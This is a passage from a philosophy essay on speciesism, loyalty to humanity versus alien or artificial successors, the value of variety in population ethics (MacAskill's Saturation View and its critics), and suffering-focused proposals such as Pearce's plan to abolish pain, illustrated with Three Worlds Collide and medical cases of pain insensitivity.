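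*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, quotes the end of the essay, where Williams says the one question left to ask is "Which side are you on?" He warns that people who hope to justify every aspect of humanity before a higher court will end in self-deception or self-hatred.

### Speciesism, tribes and castes

Singer calls the position Williams defends "speciesism", a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the criticism rests on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. If a broken leg hurts an alien as much as it hurts a human, the alien's pain matters as much. Singer adds that people who reject racism and sexism must also reject speciesism, because it is the same sort of prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice,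 and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* disputes this and agrees with the philosopher Shelly Kagan that a person can be a speciesist without being prejudiced.

Williams distinguishes siding with humanity from racism. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely stopped at "he's black" but made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favour human beings need no such claims. This is a weak defence, because a caste that gave up its false claims about biology and said only "they are not us" would be more honest but would treat the people below it no better.

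The second difference is that oppressed people can speak for themselves, so a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Animals cannot argue back, and Williams says the only question there could be about them is how we should treat them. Aliens, however, could argue back, and Williams admits that anyone who thought only about how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his better reply to the charge of racism does not apply to alien minds.

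Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several of Julian Savulescu's complaints, including that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, which Savulescu himself later wrote with Pugh and Kahane, offers a more promising answer to that complaint. It borrows two conditions for reasonable loyalty from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which are that the people share a history and that this history has produced something good. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but it is an evil one and doesn't justify favouring them. A clone of a man's wife might have all her good qualities, but he shares no history with the clone.

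Nations can satisfy both conditions even though most of their citizens never meet, for instance by building a public health service together. Humanity has produced medicine and music, but also slavery and the SS. If its record is good on balance, as most people would probably say, people may prefer a good thing of their own to a better thing of someone else's. It would still be wrong to prefer a bad thing merely because it is theirs.

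It also matters who bears the burden of the loyalty. An aristocrat who wants to keep his family's songs asks very little of anybody, but if he wants to keep his serfs, the burden falls on them. Williams notices that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, but he does not explore why. It is probably because dominant groups usually make others bear the burden. In Yudkowsky's story, humans are weaker than the Superhappies and stronger than the Babyeaters, so the same appeal to loyalty deserves more suspicion when humans use it against the Babyeaters.

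### Goods that belong to a species

Williams leaves open what people would lose if they gave in. In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that lack value for members of another. He calls this species-relativism and uses it against radical enhancement, which would raise human capacities far beyond their present limits. John Danaher's *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs the reasoning: humans should promote or honour what they value; radical enhancement may create beings of another species, whose lives may lack what humans value; so humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

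Danaher notes that the argument moves from what may happen to what people should not do. Agar supports this step with the precautionary principle, which says roughly that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be enough reason to hold back. But the principle is too vague to guide action until someone specifies which outcomes count, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should do in response.

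Danaher also asks why people should not switch to a perspective from which the new life is valuable. A defender of Agar can reply that people have to decide from the perspective they have now. Akon will be happy by the standards he later holds, but that is no reason for him to want those standards today. This is a good reply, but a Babyeater could use it equally well to defend keeping its own values.

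The weaker part of Agar's view is the claim that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. That may be true as a rule, but species is a poor guide to values. Most people would find the aims of the alien Superhappies easier to share than those of a human sadist.

### A family that nobody would trade

In her forum post *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a more personal case against letting artificial successors replace humans. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

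Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humans in which each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it, and compares this to evolution from apes. She compares the kind of change she rejects to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She also thinks building a worthy artificial successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

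She calls the preference for her own kind hardwired, and a commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and tries hard to suppress it. Another reader thought this was a bad comparison, because that urge interferes with people's other aims and a preference for kin doesn't have to. The commenter answered that his preference for humans conflicts with his other aims, since he also wants a world with more joy and more kinds of minds. He is right that people still need to decide whether to endorse an innate preference, but most people endorse loving their families and few endorse cruelty.

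The family comparison also gets some of its force from the killing and sterilising, which would be wrong even if the victims were strangers. Suppose instead that everyone now alive lives a full life, freely chooses to have no children and leaves the world to artificial minds. Some people may still want there to be human descendants, as many do now. But this wish for the family to continue is weaker than loyalty to a particular sister, because it concerns people nobody has met.

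Loyalty to a sister also does not depend much on her values. Most people would still love a sister who joined a strange religion, and would not think she had been replaced. So the comparison to family is a better reason to protect human beings than to protect their values, and the two aims can conflict. In the "True Ending" of *Three Worlds Collide*, for example, the crew kill fifteen billion humans to protect human values.

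### When the other side makes the same argument

Panickssery says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects them to agree only that everyone should have the right to prefer their own. If partial reasons work this way, aliens have them too. The Superhappies may keep their painless lives because those lives are theirs, and humans may refuse to live that way.

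Partial reasons can therefore justify refusing to let our values be replaced without justifying attacking the aliens or trying to convert them. But they cannot settle a contest in which both sides want the same thing. If two parents each want the last place in a lifeboat for their own child, each has an excellent reason, but neither reason shows who should get the place. Two civilisations that want the same galaxy would be in the same position.

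The right to prefer one's own also does not give a group a right over everyone it claims as a member. The Babyeaters may say that eating children is their way of life, but the children do not share it. A human who wants to rescue the children needs a reason other than loyalty to humanity, and their pain is one.

Artificial successors differ from aliens because humans can decline to build them. One commenter on Panickssery's post argued that not building them wrongs nobody, since minds that never exist have no preferences to frustrate. Others deny that only existing minds count, but even on the commenter's view, this argument stops applying once the successors exist, because they would then have preferences. In time they would also have a history and perhaps attachments of their own, and they could refuse replacement on the same grounds as we do.

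## Preserving different values for the sake of variety

People who value variety think that diversity among good lives makes a world better, and would do so even if no human had ever existed. They therefore mind if an alien civilisation dies out, while someone who defends human values only because they are ours has no reason to. If diversity does have this value, humans and aliens both have an impartial reason to preserve more than one way of living.

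This is a claim in population axiology. *Population axiology*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, describes the subject as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, when the two may differ in how many people ever live and in who they are. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. The average view divides that total by the number of people, and critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding. Greaves says that every existing theory faces serious objections, and that this is no coincidence. There are proofs that no theory can satisfy every principle on several lists, even though each principle seems compelling.

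### Why most theories favour copies

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill sets out a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney, starting from two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives, hardly any two of them alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

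MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Almost all prominent theories imply the opposite, because they accept two principles. The first, Pareto, is that if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better. The second, Anonymity, is that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

Suppose Variety contains only Ana, Ben and Chloe, with wellbeing of 10, 9 and 8. If Ben and Chloe rose to 10 and nothing else changed, the new world would be better than Variety, by Pareto. By Anonymity, the new world is as good as one with three copies of Ana, each at 10, because both have three people at 10. The three copies are therefore better than Variety. The proof works for any number of people, because both principles depend only on how well each life goes.

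Societies have never faced a clear choice between variety and wellbeing, because those that enforced uniformity usually also made people worse off. Digital minds could change that. A civilisation that could make them might search for the design that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, then copy it until resources ran out. According to nearly all existing theories, that would be the best possible future.

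MacAskill avoids this problem by restricting both principles to worlds with the same types of lives. Raising Ben and Chloe to 10 is still an improvement, but replacing them with two more Anas is not neutral.

### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill thinks Homogeneity is worse than Variety, and not only for the two obvious reasons. One is that people who live differently discover different things. The other is that nobody knows for certain what is valuable, and a mixed future is more likely to contain some of it. If these were the only reasons, people who knew everything worth knowing, including which life was best, would have no reason to want any other kind of life. MacAskill accepts that both reasons matter, but he gives four arguments that they are not the whole explanation.

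MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humans have felt so far. It never happens, because the same resources could produce a very slightly better moment, and the world consists of endless repeats of that one. He considers this a tremendous loss. A sceptic can reply that the sense of loss itself needs explaining, and that evolution could explain it, since creatures drawn to new things would have learned more and survived better.

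He also argues that most people offered an extremely long life would not choose to relive their best experience forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. One test of impartiality is to choose between worlds as if you had to live through every life in the one you chose, one after another. Anyone who takes that test seriously and wants variety within a life should also want variety between lives.

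The comparison works better for some goods than for others. According to the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once, but it would be horrifying for a musician to write a song, forget it and write the same song again. A commenter pointed out that the test can also favour sameness. If a person wants to practise one religion all their life, the same reasoning favours everybody practising it. People want many of the things they care about most, such as a faith or a marriage, to stay constant.

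MacAskill next argues that the first instance of some goods has special value. The first carving of Michelangelo's David was worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of lives and experiences. This seems right for achievements, but the thousandth couple's love does not seem less valuable than the first's. His remaining argument is that valuing variety helps solve several old problems in population axiology, but whether it does depends on the details of his theory.

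Other philosophers have looked for cases in which variety has no use. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, imagines a society that sends ships full of frozen embryos to distant stars, where robots will raise the first generation of permanent colonies of a million people each. Under the Unique Plan, every ship carries different embryos. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits a single set of a million embryos into identical twins, so that every ship carries the same set. This is easier, so it can send far more ships. Livermore stipulates that the extra ships more than make up for the risk that one disaster could strike every identical colony, and that the colonists do not mind having near-copies elsewhere. The Identical Plan then produces more wellbeing. Anyone who still sees some reason to choose the Unique Plan values diversity of experience itself, a position Livermore calls heteric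 welfarism, from the Greek for "different".

In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2024), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute consider whether diversity has value when nobody is left to see it. They suppose that the universe is about to end and that one space capsule will survive. Humanity can put three objects in it, chosen from three kinds, and knows only that the kinds differ. Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three of a kind, although nobody will ever see them. They then imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else about them. They lean towards using it, but admit that very great diversity may be hard for human minds to judge.

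In their last thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way, which might mean repeating one small pattern of happy matter everywhere. One of the two authors would use variety only to break ties, while the other would give up some wellbeing for it, but only a little. They tentatively conclude that variety is a weak value compared with others. If so, it would be too weak to decide most conflicts between humans and aliens, where a great deal of wellbeing is usually at stake. MacAskill's theory gives variety much more weight, at least in very large worlds.

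### How the Saturation View works

To score a world on the Saturation View, sort every experience in it by type, meaning what the experience is like: joyful or awe-struck, visual or tactile, simple or complex. How good an experience is does not affect its type. Then place the types in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each good experience adds intensity to its own point in the space and to nearby points, in proportion to how good it is, but never to the whole space. Next, convert the intensity at each point into value, using a function that rises more and more slowly and never passes a ceiling. Add up the value across the space. Do the same for bad experiences and subtract the result:

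V = ∫ C(s) f(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) f(I⁻(s)) ds

Here s is a type, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience around it, f is the function with the ceiling, and C(s) is the most value the type can contribute. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each addition of current brightens a patch less than the one before, so lighting the whole wheel requires sending current to new patches.

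The table shows a toy case with invented numbers. The types are so far apart that none affects another, each can contribute at most 1, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

| What the world contains | Total view | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of welfare in one type | 10 | 1.00 |
| 5 units in each of two distant types | 10 | 1.99 |
| 1 unit in each of ten distant types | 10 | 6.32 |
| 10 units of one kind of agony | −10 | −0.99995 |
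| 20 units of the same agony | −20 | −1.00000 |

If the two types in the second row were near-duplicates, their intensities would accumulate in the same place and the world would again score about 1. So changing the colour of an object in the background of someone's bliss is not enough.

Each unit in this table has to stand for a huge number of lives. In a later post, also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers readers and stresses that a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first. He would keep f close to a straight line until the number of near-copies is astronomical, so his theory agrees with the total view in ordinary circumstances. Eight billion people are far too few to fill any region of the space, so the theory gives almost no extra weight to protecting a human culture that only a hundred people share.

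The ceiling also limits which gambles people should take. On the total view, people who maximise expected value should prefer a tiny chance of a large enough paradise to a guaranteed excellent future. But if no world can be worth more than 100, a guaranteed world worth 50 is better than any gamble that has less than an even chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails.

### Muzak and potatoes

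MacAskill's main example of an old problem is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A million people with wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 100 million, while two billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, have a total of 200 million. Parfit imagined such lives as consisting of muzak and potatoes. On the total view, which ranks worlds by their total wellbeing, the second world is better, and for any paradise there is some larger population of barely good lives that is better.

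Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because Parfit could also reach it by small steps. Adding some people whose lives are barely worth living to the paradise, without harming anybody, does not seem to make things worse. Leveling everyone's wellbeing while raising the total then seems to make things better. Repeating these steps eventually leaves only lives of muzak and potatoes.

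Chappell (2011) argues in *Value Holism* that both steps rely on judging each life in isolation. On a holistic view, the value an extra life adds depends on which other lives exist, just as a mediocre painting can spoil a collection of masterpieces. Chappell proposes that less distinct lives count for less, so levelling may make the world worse if it also makes people more alike. Chappell thinks the conclusion would no longer seem repugnant if each barely good life offered some small excellence found nowhere else. Livermore makes a similar point about the philosopher David Heyd, who described a world "swarming" with such people. The creatures in a swarm all look the same, so Heyd may have been repelled partly by their sameness.

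The Saturation View needs one more assumption to block Parfit's steps. If barely good experiences came in enough different types, they could fill the entire space, so MacAskill assumes that they can fill only a limited part of it, however many there are. He offers some independent support for this. For example, he claims that a flash of creative insight cannot be barely good, whereas few kinds of experience exist only in a weak form. But he also says that people may choose the structure of the space so that the theory gives acceptable answers.

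Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for this, because the theory rests on its creators' intuitions rather than on independent facts. All moral theories depend on intuitions at some point, so this criticism does not refute the theory. But it weakens MacAskill's argument that variety must be valuable because it solves the Repugnant Conclusion, since much of the solution comes from an assumption chosen partly to produce it.

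### When suffering repeats

The last two rows of the table are the most disturbing. Doubling the agony lowers the world's value by only 0.00005. If somebody also felt a faint pleasure of 0.0001 units, of a type nobody had felt before, the world would be better overall even though it contained twice the agony. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering", and he considers how his view handles very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

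MacAskill considers two alternatives. One is to count suffering in full however often it repeats. There would then be a limit to how good a world could be but none to how bad it could be, so people who maximised expected value might have to give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a minute chance of a large enough hell. A large enough number of lives slightly worse than nothing would also outweigh any paradise. The other alternative is to keep a limit on the total badness of suffering but set it much higher than the limit on the total value of happiness. Some large and varied population of sufferers would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. MacAskill is not sure whether that is a flaw.

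He defends the floor by arguing that other theories with a floor do no better. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. Pressing a button will create one barely happy life if the universe is empty, and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If badness has a floor and the full universe is close enough to it, you should press the button. This shows that the problem is widespread, but that is not much of a reason to accept it.

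Chappell encountered the problem fifteen years earlier when considering factory farms. If most caged hens have nearly identical experiences, then discounting duplicates makes factory farming less bad than it seems, which Chappell found "somewhat disconcerting". Baum and Owe considered whether it would be better to put three people with the same excruciating pain in their capsule or three with different pains. They found it hard to decide, but tentatively chose the same pain.

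The most convincing answer is Livermore's, that only the diversity of good experiences should count in a world's favour, and that suffering should count the same whether it is common or rare. The billionth hen in pain suffers as much as the first. But a similar argument applies to happiness, since the billionth copy of a happy person can enjoy life as much as the first.

### Who benefits from variety?

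The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. *The Reified Referent*, a post that develops the objection, argues that a pattern that perhaps nobody ever experiences cannot matter morally, and that people who say it does have invented somebody to experience it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter thought variety is good because it benefits people, who would be bored if they never met anybody different.

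The objection is hard to resist when the choice is whom to rescue. One commenter on the forum post about variety imagined choosing between saving eleven identical people and ten different ones. The eleven would say that there is one more of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify to the eleventh person a decision to save the ten instead.

MacAskill replies that if nothing can be good unless it is good for somebody, then art, knowledge and nature have no value of their own either. He also returns to the comparison with a single life. A person who chooses a varied life over endless repeats of the best moment gives some of their future selves less than the maximum, and those selves have no complaint. If the boundaries between people do not matter deeply, then a person who gets a slightly less blissful life for the sake of variety has no complaint either. He says the view probably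 will not move readers who do not share the intuition about Variety.

The reply about art is fair. The reply about boundaries between people proves too much, because it would also let some people's happiness make up for others' agony, as a patient's later health makes up for a painful operation. Many people think this is the mistake a society makes when it sacrifices some of its members.

Another reader worried that the theory would favour giving extra money to one tycoon in a world of equals, because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill answers that being richer or happier does not by itself make a life a new type. But if the tycoon's life were different in kind, the theory could favour inequality. He also prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, because counting whole lives would give people with very unusual lives a stronger claim to help than ordinary people who were worse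 off.

Livermore considers a medicine that can save either a few members of a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity favours saving the members of the rare culture. Livermore suggests that equal respect for persons may outweigh diversity in this case, but that diversity might be used to decide who should receive a scarce fertility treatment, since that choice mostly affects who will exist. This is a sensible limit, because variety should count for more in deciding which minds to create than in deciding whom to save.

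In *Eigenism*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) discounts copies without appealing to an impartial pattern. He proposes that agents add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships each individual carries. Individuals who carry the same information split the weight for it. If a thousand identical copies of an AI each have wellbeing of 10, each gets a weight of one thousandth, and the weighted sum is 10. Deleting 999 of them gives the last copy the full weight, so the sum is still 10. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. On MacAskill's view, by contrast, deleting happy copies is normally a serious loss.

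Hendrycks uses the same arithmetic to argue against replacing humanity with trillions of barely happy AIs. The AIs would have little in common with existing people except generic information, and they would have to divide the credit for it among themselves, so their total contribution would stay below a fixed limit however many there were. They would also take some of that credit from people who were better off, so adding them would be a net loss.

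Hendrycks praises varied societies over uniform ones, but his theory gives little weight to alien minds because it measures distinctiveness relative to a pattern that already exists. A wonderful civilisation in another galaxy that shares nothing with us would have a weight close to zero, however varied its members were. His view amounts to loyalty to one's own community, with an added reason not to let that community become uniform.

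### Species, cultures and predators

On Livermore's theory, species matter because their members experience the world in different ways, so losing the last octopuses would be worse than losing one of two similar species of ant. Livermore suggests measuring this variety by starting with one kind of experience, repeatedly adding the nearest remaining kind, and summing the distances. In practice, people can make only rough comparisons, such as judging a horse's experience to be closer to a cat's than to an octopus's.

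On this view, the disappearance of the Neanderthals was also a grave loss, and so is that of human languages, religions and worldviews. Livermore cites an estimate that 90 percent of today's languages will be extinct or severely endangered within a century.

Diversity also bears on whether humans should stop animals from eating each other. Livermore imagines a programme that limits wild populations with contraceptives and gives predators vegetarian food and toys that behave like prey. The programme might half-domesticate wild animals and make their lives more alike, which Livermore sees as a possible reason to reform farms first, even if the programme would prevent suffering more cheaply. This argument is weak if the loss of variety is small and the suffering is large. A gazelle gets nothing from living in a more varied world, and its pain counts in full under Livermore's own principle.

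Livermore points out that heteric welfarism gives no special weight to the species and cultures that happen to exist. It could equally support bringing back extinct animals or building artificial minds with experiences that nobody has ever had. If a new kind of mind would add more variety than an old one, and there is room for only one of them, the theory favours the new one.

### Varied experiences without varied values

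All of these theories treat varied experiences or varied lives as good, but none of them shows that it is good for minds to have different values. Chappell comes closest, remarking that diversity of "fundamental goals" seems to matter more than diversity of hair colour, but does not develop the point. Baum and Owe find it plausible that a range of moral views is part of what makes society beautiful. They also acknowledge the difficulty that anyone confident in their own morality will think that people with a different one are pursuing worse ends.

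Alien experiences often do not require alien values. A bat finds its way by echoes, which must feel unlike anything in human life, but a person could in principle acquire the bat's senses and still love their children and hate injustice. People who share a value can also live very differently, as a mathematician and an explorer do when both care about discovery.

Some experiences, however, are possible only for those who hold a particular value. The imaginary beings who heap stones in prime numbers may feel joy when a heap reaches 97. A human visitor could count the stones and understand the joy, but could not feel it without coming to care about prime heaps. The same is probably true of religious devotion, and of whatever the Superhappies feel when they share their minds. If such experiences are good and very unlike others, variety is a reason for somebody to hold the values that make them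 possible.

The value of varied experience is not a reason to let values radically unlike ours shape the future. A few planets of beings who care about building heaps of stones would supply the experience of heap-building, whereas such beings in control of the galaxy would want stones everywhere. If only experience counts, a machine that made them falsely believe they were building heaps would supply it too. MacAskill suggests that future groups could agree to explore different ways of living, since each would gain from variety that none would produce alone. But they would agree to this only if they already valued variety. The surest way to get the greatest variety of experience would be for the love of variety to be the only value shaping the future, so valuing varied lives may be a reason to give everyone the same ultimate aim.

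The Babyeaters example shows how much a world's score depends on the way suffering is counted. Suppose that the adults have ten units of welfare, split between two kinds of satisfaction that no other species has, and that the children suffer a hundred units of a single kind of agony. The total view scores this world at −90. With the toy function, the adults contribute 1.99 and the children subtract 1.00, so the world scores 0.99 and counts as better than an empty one. Anyone who finds that absurd has a strong reason to follow Livermore and count the agony in full, which lowers the score to about −98.

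Variety might still be a reason to preserve other parts of Babyeater life, such as honour, friendship and art. It could even be a reason to prefer the Superhappies' terms, which keep the hunt but not the self-aware victims, to a plan that erased the whole culture. But the pride that Babyeaters take in overcoming their love for a child may depend on losing a real child. If so, variety is a reason to regret having to end that experience, but not nearly a strong enough reason to let it continue.

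This argument supports giving humans a share of the future, but not all of it. MacAskill says that even a joyful and highly diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its forms of life came from humans and none was "inhuman, AI or alien-ish". For example, if the space of good experiences had a hundred equal regions and human-like experiences could fill five of them, a future with only human-like life could be worth at most 5, while a future with everything else could be worth up to 95. Losing humanity would then lose far less value than filling the universe with only human-like life.

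The regions need not be equal, though. The term C(s) in the formula sets how much each type is worth, and Forethought's theory relies on considered moral judgement to decide which variety is "variety worth having". Humans making that judgement may well decide that music and friendship deserve large regions and that the joys of heaping stones deserve a very small one. The heap-builders would choose different sizes. Whoever decides, the human share belongs to human-like experiences, which other minds might one day have without any humans being there.

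## Ending suffering by changing minds

People who prize variety can regret the end of a Babyeater tradition and still want it to end. People who give priority to preventing suffering go further, because they would change what the Babyeaters want. Their argument has four premises:

1. Severe suffering is bad, whoever feels it.
2. Some values require severe suffering, or permit it.
3. It is possible to change those values.
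4. Nothing good about keeping them outweighs the suffering.

If all four are true, anyone who can make the change has a strong reason to do so, unless a gentler method would end the suffering equally well. Most moral views accept that severe suffering is bad whoever feels it, although MacAskill's theory would give it less weight in a world already full of the same agony. The disputes are mostly about what would be lost by making the change.

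Changing the Babyeaters' minds would take away the adults' holiest practice, and perhaps some of the honour and friendship tied to it, but it is hard to see how that loss could outweigh the children's agony.

The Superhappies apply the same argument to humans, whose values permit pain without requiring it. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu promises that when a child anywhere calls for its pain to stop, her people will answer, even if it takes 65,536 ships. The argument is weaker for humans because most human children suffer far less than a child being digested, and many adults think a life without any pain would lack something important.

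Akon argues that the Superhappies, like him, must think some pain is worth having, because they feel other creatures' pain as their own. The Lady 3rd replies that their empathy merely happens to work that way, and that if they met a species they could not repair, they would change their empathy so that they still wanted to relieve its pain but no longer felt it. If that is possible, people can be compassionate without suffering themselves.

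### How far each theory goes

In *The world destruction argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) defines negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative wellbeing. On this view, happiness counts for nothing in itself, so no amount of it can justify keeping values that cause suffering. Knutsson finds this appealing partly because he cannot detect that he has ever had an experience better than neutral. He says that even his major accomplishments mainly brought relief. Many people would describe their own lives differently, and Knutsson says he is unsure what more he could say to them.

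*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several views that give suffering less priority than this one does, but more than classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Others think that helping those who exist matters more than creating happy new people, or that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture.

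The table uses invented numbers to show what each theory implies about four changes. On the threshold view, happiness can make up for ordinary pains but never for torture.

| Change | Suffering it ends | Happiness it costs | Negative utilitarianism | Threshold view | Classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters stop eating conscious children | 100 (extreme) | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
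| A few people escape torture, but everyone's pleasures fade | 10 (extreme) | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heartbreak ends, but love becomes shallower | 3 (moderate) | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Heartbreak ends, and love stays as rich | 3 (moderate) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three theories support changing the Babyeaters, but only negative utilitarianism supports ending heartbreak no matter what else is lost. Classical utilitarians might even introduce new suffering if it brought enough happiness. They would reliably side with the Superhappies only if people could lose their pain without losing much else.

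### Pearce's programme

The British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all living things in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, a collection of his essays, Pearce (2017) calls himself a negative utilitarian but says that people don't have to be utilitarians of any kind to support the plan.

Pearce would replace pain with what he calls gradients of wellbeing. Pain is useful because it lets an animal feel that one state is worse than another, but one state can be worse than another without being bad. Suppose a person's feelings range from −5 with a burnt hand to +5 with a healthy one. If the range moved up to between +5 and +15, the burnt hand would still feel ten points worse than the healthy one, but it would no longer hurt.

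Yudkowsky makes this point mathematically in his essay *Serious Stories*. If an agent always picks the option with the highest expected score, adding a trillion to every score changes none of its choices. He warns that human brains have separate circuits for reward and punishment, so the mathematics alone does not show that people would behave the same way after the change. He still guesses that such a change could work.

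According to Pearce, better living conditions cannot end suffering, because each person's mood keeps returning to a partly inherited level. He cites studies suggesting that people paralysed in accidents are typically no unhappier six months later than before. Sotala and Gloor cite contrary research indicating that people, on average, never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce. So circumstances matter more than Pearce implies, though temperament may still set limits that social reform cannot remove.

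Pearce considers three methods. Wireheading would produce constant bliss, but people who always felt equally good would stop responding to their surroundings and not want to raise children. Better drugs might work, but he doubts that anyone wants to medicate every child from birth. He prefers genetic engineering, modeled on the few people who are almost always very happy yet remain energetic and respond sensibly to events. He expects parents who can choose their children's genes to choose cheerful temperaments and low sensitivity to pain.

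Much of this determines what future people will be like rather than altering anyone who already exists, so strictly speaking it is not modification. It also aims at feelings more than values, and a cheerful person can care about the same things as a gloomy one.

Pearce's plan for predators is more drastic. In his essay *Reprogramming Predators* (BLTC, 2009, last updated 2015), he observes that people kill a dog that has killed a toddler but watch a lion suffocate a zebra as evening entertainment. He thinks a zebra can suffer about as much as a toddler. He does not blame the lion, which has to eat meat and has no idea what the zebra feels.

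One solution is to give predators contraceptives until they die out, and to control the numbers of their former prey in the same way. The other is to keep the predators, feed them meat grown from cells, and change their behaviour through their genes or brain implants that reward them for being peaceful. Pearce sees a hint of what is possible in Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004 and guarded them against leopards and other lions.

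Some people object that a lion that does not hunt is no longer a true lion. Pearce replies that male lions also naturally kill the cubs of defeated rivals, and that about a third of all cubs die this way. A treatment that gave serial killers empathy would also take away their former identities, but he does not think that would be a reason to withhold it. This is a good answer to the claim that behaviour deserves protection because it is natural. The practical difficulties are greater. For example, the herbivores might multiply and starve if the contraceptives failed. Pearce calls the project a sketch and wants researchers to model the side effects before anyone intervenes.

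Lions are also an easier case than Babyeaters. A lion has no opinion about whether hunting is right, so making it peaceful doesn't go against anything it believes. A Babyeater would see the same kind of change as the destruction of its morality.

### People who feel little or no pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them are badly injured as a result. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose family discovered his condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without hurting him. He also bit himself and repeatedly knocked his head, fracturing his skull several times. His early development was otherwise normal.

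The figures are worst for a related disorder that also prevents sweating. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* reviews 181 patients, of whom 75% had mutilated themselves and 64% had broken bones or deformed joints. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that nearly 20% of children with the disorder died before age three in older studies, though better care has since improved their chances. Some of this harm has causes other than the lack of pain. Children who cannot sweat can die of overheating, and 75% of the patients in the review had an intellectual disability.

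These disorders remove pain's warning as well as its unpleasantness, whereas Pearce wants to remove only the unpleasantness. In his slides for *The Fate of the Meat World*, he suggests that intelligent prostheses or dips in pleasure could supply the warning. He compares the result to pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise pain but do not mind it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because they may also fail to pull their hands away from a flame.

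The case of a Scottish patient offers more encouragement. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman, later identified by the press as Jo Cameron, who had a thumb operation at a hospital in Inverness when she was 66. The operation is normally painful, but afterwards she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at zero. She had a rare deletion near a gene called FAAH, and a common variant that makes the gene less active. The enzyme that FAAH produces breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people.

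She was married with two children, and the doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. This is some evidence that a person can live a long and affectionate life with very little pain or fear.

But she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, and she had not felt the severe arthritis that was destroying her hip. She also frequently forgot words mid-sentence. The evidence comes from one patient, much of it from her own account, and the questionnaires did not measure grief or sympathy. Her son, who inherited the deletion but not the common variant, has a milder insensitivity to pain. Drugs designed to imitate this effect by blocking the enzyme had failed in trials.

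So Pearce's plan is not absurd, but it is not safe to assume that engineers could remove suffering and leave everything else in place. Cameron's case falls well short of the plan because she also lost some of the warning that pain provides.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

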